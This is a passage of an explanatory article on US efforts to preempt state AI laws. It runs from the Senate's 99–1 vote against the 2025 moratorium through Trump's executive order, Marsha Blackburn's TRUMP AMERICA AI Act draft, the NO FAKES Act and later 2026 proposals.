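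The exception was Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had announced on Sunday that he would not run for re-election. He does not appear to have explained his vote. Perrigo and Chow (2025), in *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation*, quoted an unnamed person with knowledge of the matter who thought it might have been a mistake. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senate Scraps Controversial AI Moratorium In Overnight Voting Session* reported his vote alongside his remark that retiring left him free to "call balls and strikes as I see fit". He made that remark on Sunday about his decision to retire, so it doesn't explain why he voted to keep the moratorium.

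### What the 99 votes measured

Opponents of the moratorium considered the margin decisive. Markey said it "sent a clear message" that Congress would not sell out children and local communities to technology companies. Three weeks later, Loesel (2025) argued in *The Senate Flashed a Yellow Light on AI* that the vote was so lopsided that a similar proposal would be "dead on arrival" as an independent bill.

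The 99–1 margin doesn't measure opposition to the moratorium, because some senators who had favoured it voted to strike it. Cruz wrote the Senate's version and defended the compromise on the floor, then voted to remove the provision minutes later, apparently without having changed his mind about preemption. Cynthia Lummis and Chuck Grassley of Iowa also voted to remove it, after leaning towards the moratorium in the days before the vote. Thune did the same, although the Senate's leadership had initially backed the provision, according to the Associated Press.

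By 4 a.m. Cruz had given up and the amendment was going to pass, so these senators had no practical reason to vote against it. A no vote would not have saved the moratorium, and it would have put them on record against Republican governors and bereaved parents. Senators in that position could easily vote with the winning side whatever they thought of the policy.

The vote was also on a narrower question than preemption. Because Cruz had withdrawn the compromise, the Senate deleted the ten-year version, with its conditions on broadband money. Senators never voted on the five-year version or on replacing state AI laws with federal ones. A senator could consistently favour a national standard and still want this provision out of the budget bill.

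### Whether Blackburn's switch was decisive

The count before Cruz gave up is a better guide to real opposition than the 99–1 vote. With all 100 senators voting, the amendment to strike needed 51 votes, because an amendment fails on a tie. Three other amendments failed 50–50 that night. Before the deal, the 47 Democrats and independents had four firm Republican allies, for a total of 51: Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Johnson.

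That made exactly 51 votes against the moratorium. By this count, Blackburn's agreement with Cruz on Sunday reduced the opposition to 50, which would have let the moratorium survive, and her withdrawal on Monday restored the 51 votes needed to remove it.

Once Collins backed the amendment, its supporters had 52 votes and could have won without Blackburn. But Blackburn was leading the amendment when Collins signed on, and it is not clear that Collins would have joined others in opposing a deal that Blackburn still supported. Nguyen, who left Johnson out of her count, had the Senate tied at 50–50 after Blackburn's withdrawal and treated Collins's vote as the one that probably killed the moratorium.

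The same numbers give reason to doubt Cruz's claim that the deal would have passed easily. If Blackburn had stayed but Hawley, Paul and Johnson had joined every Democrat in opposing the deal, the vote would have been 50–50, and Vice President JD Vance could have broken the tie in Cruz's favour. If Collins had also voted no, the deal would have failed. Cruz might well have won, especially with a public endorsement from Trump, but he would have won easily only if some of the Republican holdouts or a few Democrats had supported the deal.

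All these counts rely on what senators said they would do, which is weaker evidence than a vote. A senator can announce opposition to win concessions, then drop it after getting them. Blackburn herself changed sides twice in two days. Hawley, Paul and Johnson had objected to the ten-year text, but the Senate never tested whether they would have opposed a five-year version or resisted a direct request from Trump, or whether the 47 senators on the other side would have stayed united.

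Even so, Blackburn's switch was probably decisive, and her influence on other senators may have mattered more than her own vote. Lindsey Graham had been waiting to see whether she and Cruz could agree. While she supported the compromise, Republicans could tell constituents that the moratorium's best-known critic in their party was satisfied. After she withdrew, anyone who stayed with Cruz would have had to defend the burden clause without her support.

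### Passage without the moratorium

Removing the moratorium also helped Republican leaders with the more urgent problem of finding the 50 votes they needed for the whole budget bill, which they still had not secured at 6 a.m. on Tuesday. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the AI provision had been a major sticking point for some conservatives. The Senate passed the bill 51–50 at 12:02 p.m., with Vance breaking the tie. Collins, Paul and Tillis were the only Republicans to vote against it.

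Campaigners had already started calling House Republicans to make sure the moratorium did not come back, according to Axios. The House passed the Senate's text unchanged on 3 July by 218 votes to 214. Trump signed it the next day, and states remained free to enforce their AI laws.

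## Blackburn's own federal AI bill and later attempts to override state laws

The campaign for preemption continued after the Senate's vote. In the autumn of 2025 House Republican leaders tried to add it to the annual defence bill, but they gave up in early December. Trump now took a side in public, calling in November for "one Federal Standard" on AI in place of 50 state regimes, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, recounts. On 11 December he signed an executive order against state AI laws.

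### Trump's executive order

A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump used the order to have the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered "onerous", and asked his advisers to draft a national standard for Congress to pass.

Like Cruz's provision, the order used broadband money as leverage. Cruz had offered new money to states that accepted the pause, but Trump offered none. His order applied to the BEAD money, usually estimated at about $21 billion, that was left over after his administration cut the cost of the states' broadband plans. Commerce was to deny this money to states with onerous AI laws "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

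That qualification matters because Congress sets the terms of BEAD, and the Senate had removed Cruz's condition from the budget bill. A state that lost money could argue that Commerce had no authority to impose such a condition on its own. The order also targeted fewer laws than Cruz's pause, which would have covered most state rules written for AI. Commerce had to identify particular laws, especially any that made AI models alter truthful outputs or forced companies to make disclosures that might violate the First Amendment, and the ELVIS Act does neither.

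Most of the agencies' work was due by 11 March 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation found that only the Justice Department met the deadline, by creating its task force on 9 January. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act

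Eight days after Trump signed the order, Blackburn published an outline of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a bill to write the order into law. The bill's full name ends with "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry". In her announcement, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she praised Trump for seeking federal standards "instead of pushing AI amnesty". Mike Davis had used that phrase for her deal with Cruz. He and Bannon endorsed the new bill.

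Blackburn released a full 291-page discussion draft of her federal AI bill on 18 March 2026. "The president asked me to take a shot at drafting this," she told a Commerce Committee hearing that day, according to Roll Call (*AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*, 2026). A White House spokesperson did not comment directly on her proposal, but a source told Axios that she had been working on it with the White House (*Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda*, 2026).

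Most of Blackburn's draft bill imposes new obligations on technology companies. Chatbot developers would have to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. People harmed by an AI system could sue its developer, as could state attorneys general. The draft would also end Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, and declare that training AI on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to submit them to the Energy Department for evaluation or face fines of at least $1 million a day.

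Blackburn took much of this from other senators' bills, including some by Hawley and Cantwell, who had opposed the moratorium. She also included two of her own bills.

### The Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act

Blackburn has promoted the Kids Online Safety Act since 2022. It would require social media companies and similar platforms to take reasonable care that the features they use to keep under-17s online do not contribute to harms such as mental health disorders and severe harassment. Parents would control their children's privacy settings, and users could switch to a feed that does not rely on their personal data. The Senate passed an earlier version 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. By March 2026 a House committee had advanced a weaker version that covers fewer harms and omits the duty of care.

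The NO FAKES Act, which she sponsors with Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, would do nationally much of what the ELVIS Act does in Tennessee. It would give people a property right over "digital replicas" of their voice and likeness. The *NO FAKES Act of 2025* defines these as "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic" representations of an identifiable person, so unlike the ELVIS Act it does not cover human impersonators. Anyone who publishes a replica without permission would be liable, as would a company that supplies a product "primarily designed" to make unauthorised replicas of specific people or markets its product for that purpose.

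The NO FAKES Act has advanced further than the larger draft. Its sponsors introduced a revised version on 20 May 2026 with a procedure for restoring material that platforms wrongly remove. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, as Donaldson (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, although some senators still worried about its effect on free speech. The House Judiciary Committee had not yet taken up its own version, and neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill since. Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium, is one of the bill's sponsors. The bill's supporters include OpenAI, YouTube, IBM and the major record companies, according to the sponsors' announcement, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026).

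### Which state laws the draft would override

Blackburn's draft would leave most state AI laws in force, although she promised "one federal rulebook". According to her office's summary, the March draft exempts "any generally applicable law that may address artificial intelligence". This exemption resembles the one in her compromise with Cruz, but without the burden clause.

The exemption also matters less than it did in 2025, when the moratorium would have blocked every state AI law that did not fit an exception. Under Blackburn's draft, a state law aimed at AI stays in force unless a specific provision overrides it or it conflicts with a federal rule.

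According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), some of the bill's provisions override conflicting state laws, but its titles on children's online safety and chatbots let states set stricter protections than the federal rules. The firm thought many state laws on bias audits, transparency and algorithmic accountability might survive, and warned companies not to assume they could stop complying with them.

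The December outline would have overridden more state law. According to *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, its fourth section would have overridden state rules on how developers of the most advanced models manage catastrophic risk, and required those developers to follow federal rules on risk protocols and incident reports instead. California had passed a state law of this kind three months earlier. The March summary lists neither the override nor the federal rules.

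The March draft preempts state law most clearly on digital replicas, where the ELVIS Act is at stake. The NO FAKES Act overrides state-law claims over replicas in "an expressive work", such as a song or a film. But it exempts claims under state laws "in existence, as of January 2, 2025", and by then the ELVIS Act had been in force for six months. The exemption covers claims over both replicas and products "capable of producing" them, so it protects the ELVIS Act's rule on voice use as well as its rule on tools, which the five-year compromise had left especially exposed.

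Barnes & Thornburg found that Blackburn's draft exempts existing laws. Donaldson, writing about the separate NO FAKES bill, cited the ELVIS Act as an example of a law that would survive, and Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, thought the act was likely to survive. The December outline had been less reassuring because it proposed to "largely preempt" state laws on digital replicas without explaining which ones would remain.

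The cutoff date would mainly hurt states that had no such law by January 2025. They could still pass laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas, but they could not create new claims over an AI-generated song. Tennessee would be less affected, but if its legislators later added a claim to the ELVIS Act to cover a new kind of imitation made possible by new AI products, federal law might override the addition.

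### Whether Blackburn changed her position

When Blackburn withdrew from the compromise in 2025, she said Congress should pass federal protections, namely the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework, before any preemption of state laws.

Her draft meets part of that condition. It contains the Kids Online Safety Act, and the draft's protections and preemption would both take effect 180 days after enactment. But the March summary does not list a general privacy law. It also omits the right, included in the December outline, to sue companies that train AI on personal data without consent.

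Her description of state laws changed more. In July 2025 she defended the states for acting where Congress had failed. By December she was complaining, as the moratorium's supporters had, that a "patchwork of state laws" had hindered innovation. She was running for governor in a strongly Republican state, so she had an obvious reason to present the bill as Trump's agenda. But the draft itself does little about the patchwork, and she had not reversed her position on the substance.

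Much of the criticism of the draft was that it regulated too much and preempted too little. Latham & Watkins, in *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), considered the draft's approach to preemption more limited than the White House's. IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* said the draft ran counter to the executive order it was supposed to write into law. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, was harsher. In *Blackburn’s Discussion Draft Is Not a Serious Starting Point*, she called it "a mood board for a set of long-standing grievances with Big Tech".

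Those objections are fair if the aim is a single light national standard, which Trump called for in his order. They are weaker against Blackburn's condition that federal regulation come first.

Many of the draft's supporters had fought the moratorium. In April Blackburn's office published *What They Are Saying* (2026), a collection of endorsements from groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation, a critic of the 2025 compromise. The Recording Industry Association of America and the Nashville Songwriters Association International also supported the draft. The Alliance for a Better Future, an advocacy group, wrote that the draft handled preemption "with care and thoughtfulness". Some statements were more guarded. The Alliance for Secure AI, for example, called parts of the draft "a strong starting point" for negotiation. The list named no major AI company, although OpenAI endorsed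 the NO FAKES Act a month later.

### Other proposals in 2026

The White House published legislative recommendations on 20 March, two days after Blackburn's draft. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", a phrase close to the wording of the burden clause. States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those on fraud and child protection, but would not regulate AI development or penalise developers for what other people do with their models. The limit on penalties could threaten the ELVIS Act's rule on tools, which comes close to penalising developers in this way. But the White House also asked Congress to consider a federal law on digital replicas.

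Blackburn welcomed the framework in April and said her bill "would accomplish the goals" Trump had set out. She listed six goals, from protecting children to training workers. Latham & Watkins counted seven, including preemption, which she left out, although she praised the call for "one rulebook". The two proposals also differ on copyright, because the White House wanted to leave the fair use question to the courts. The framework remains a set of nonbinding recommendations.

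On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would preempt some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), compared with the five years Blackburn briefly accepted. The draft would also set federal rules for developers of the most advanced models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could displace several state laws that impose obligations on developers, including three on frontier models. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

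The White House also reportedly offered to accept child-safety and likeness laws in exchange for preemption. That trade would come closer to meeting Blackburn's stated condition than the moratorium did, but its value to her would depend on whether Congress adopted the strong version of the Kids Online Safety Act and how many state laws were preempted.

By September senators were negotiating a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Blackburn does not appear to have taken a public position on this draft or the House one.

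None of these proposals has become law. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed any general preemption of state AI laws, and states could still enforce them.

### Blackburn's election and the next Congress

Blackburn won the election for governor of Tennessee on 3 November 2026 and will be the first woman to hold the office. She received 45.5% of the vote, according to *Blackburn pivots to affordability after surviving blue wave as Tennessee governor-elect* (Bacallao, 2026). She beat Jerri Green, a Democratic member of the Memphis City Council, by 2.5 points, the closest margin in 130 years according to *Tennessee elects first female governor; Blackburn outlines plans for cost of living* (Davis, 2026). A conservative independent took roughly 10%.

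Blackburn has said that she will not resign from the Senate until she is sworn in as governor, which will let her choose her own interim replacement (Bacallao, 2026, *Tennessee elects Blackburn as first female governor by thin margin*). Her bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January. Coons could reintroduce the NO FAKES Act without her, but the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act has no equally obvious sponsor, and the reference to Trump in its name will appeal less to the next Congress.

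Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January, so Republicans cannot use reconciliation to pass preemption on their own, as they tried to do in 2025. Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, and Cantwell is in line to take over. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the state patchwork to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Trump would have to sign it, or Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override his veto.

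As governor, Blackburn will have no vote on such a bill. She will sign or veto Tennessee's AI bills, and if Congress or the Commerce Department again makes broadband money conditional on suspending the state's AI laws, her administration will have to decide whether to accept the condition.
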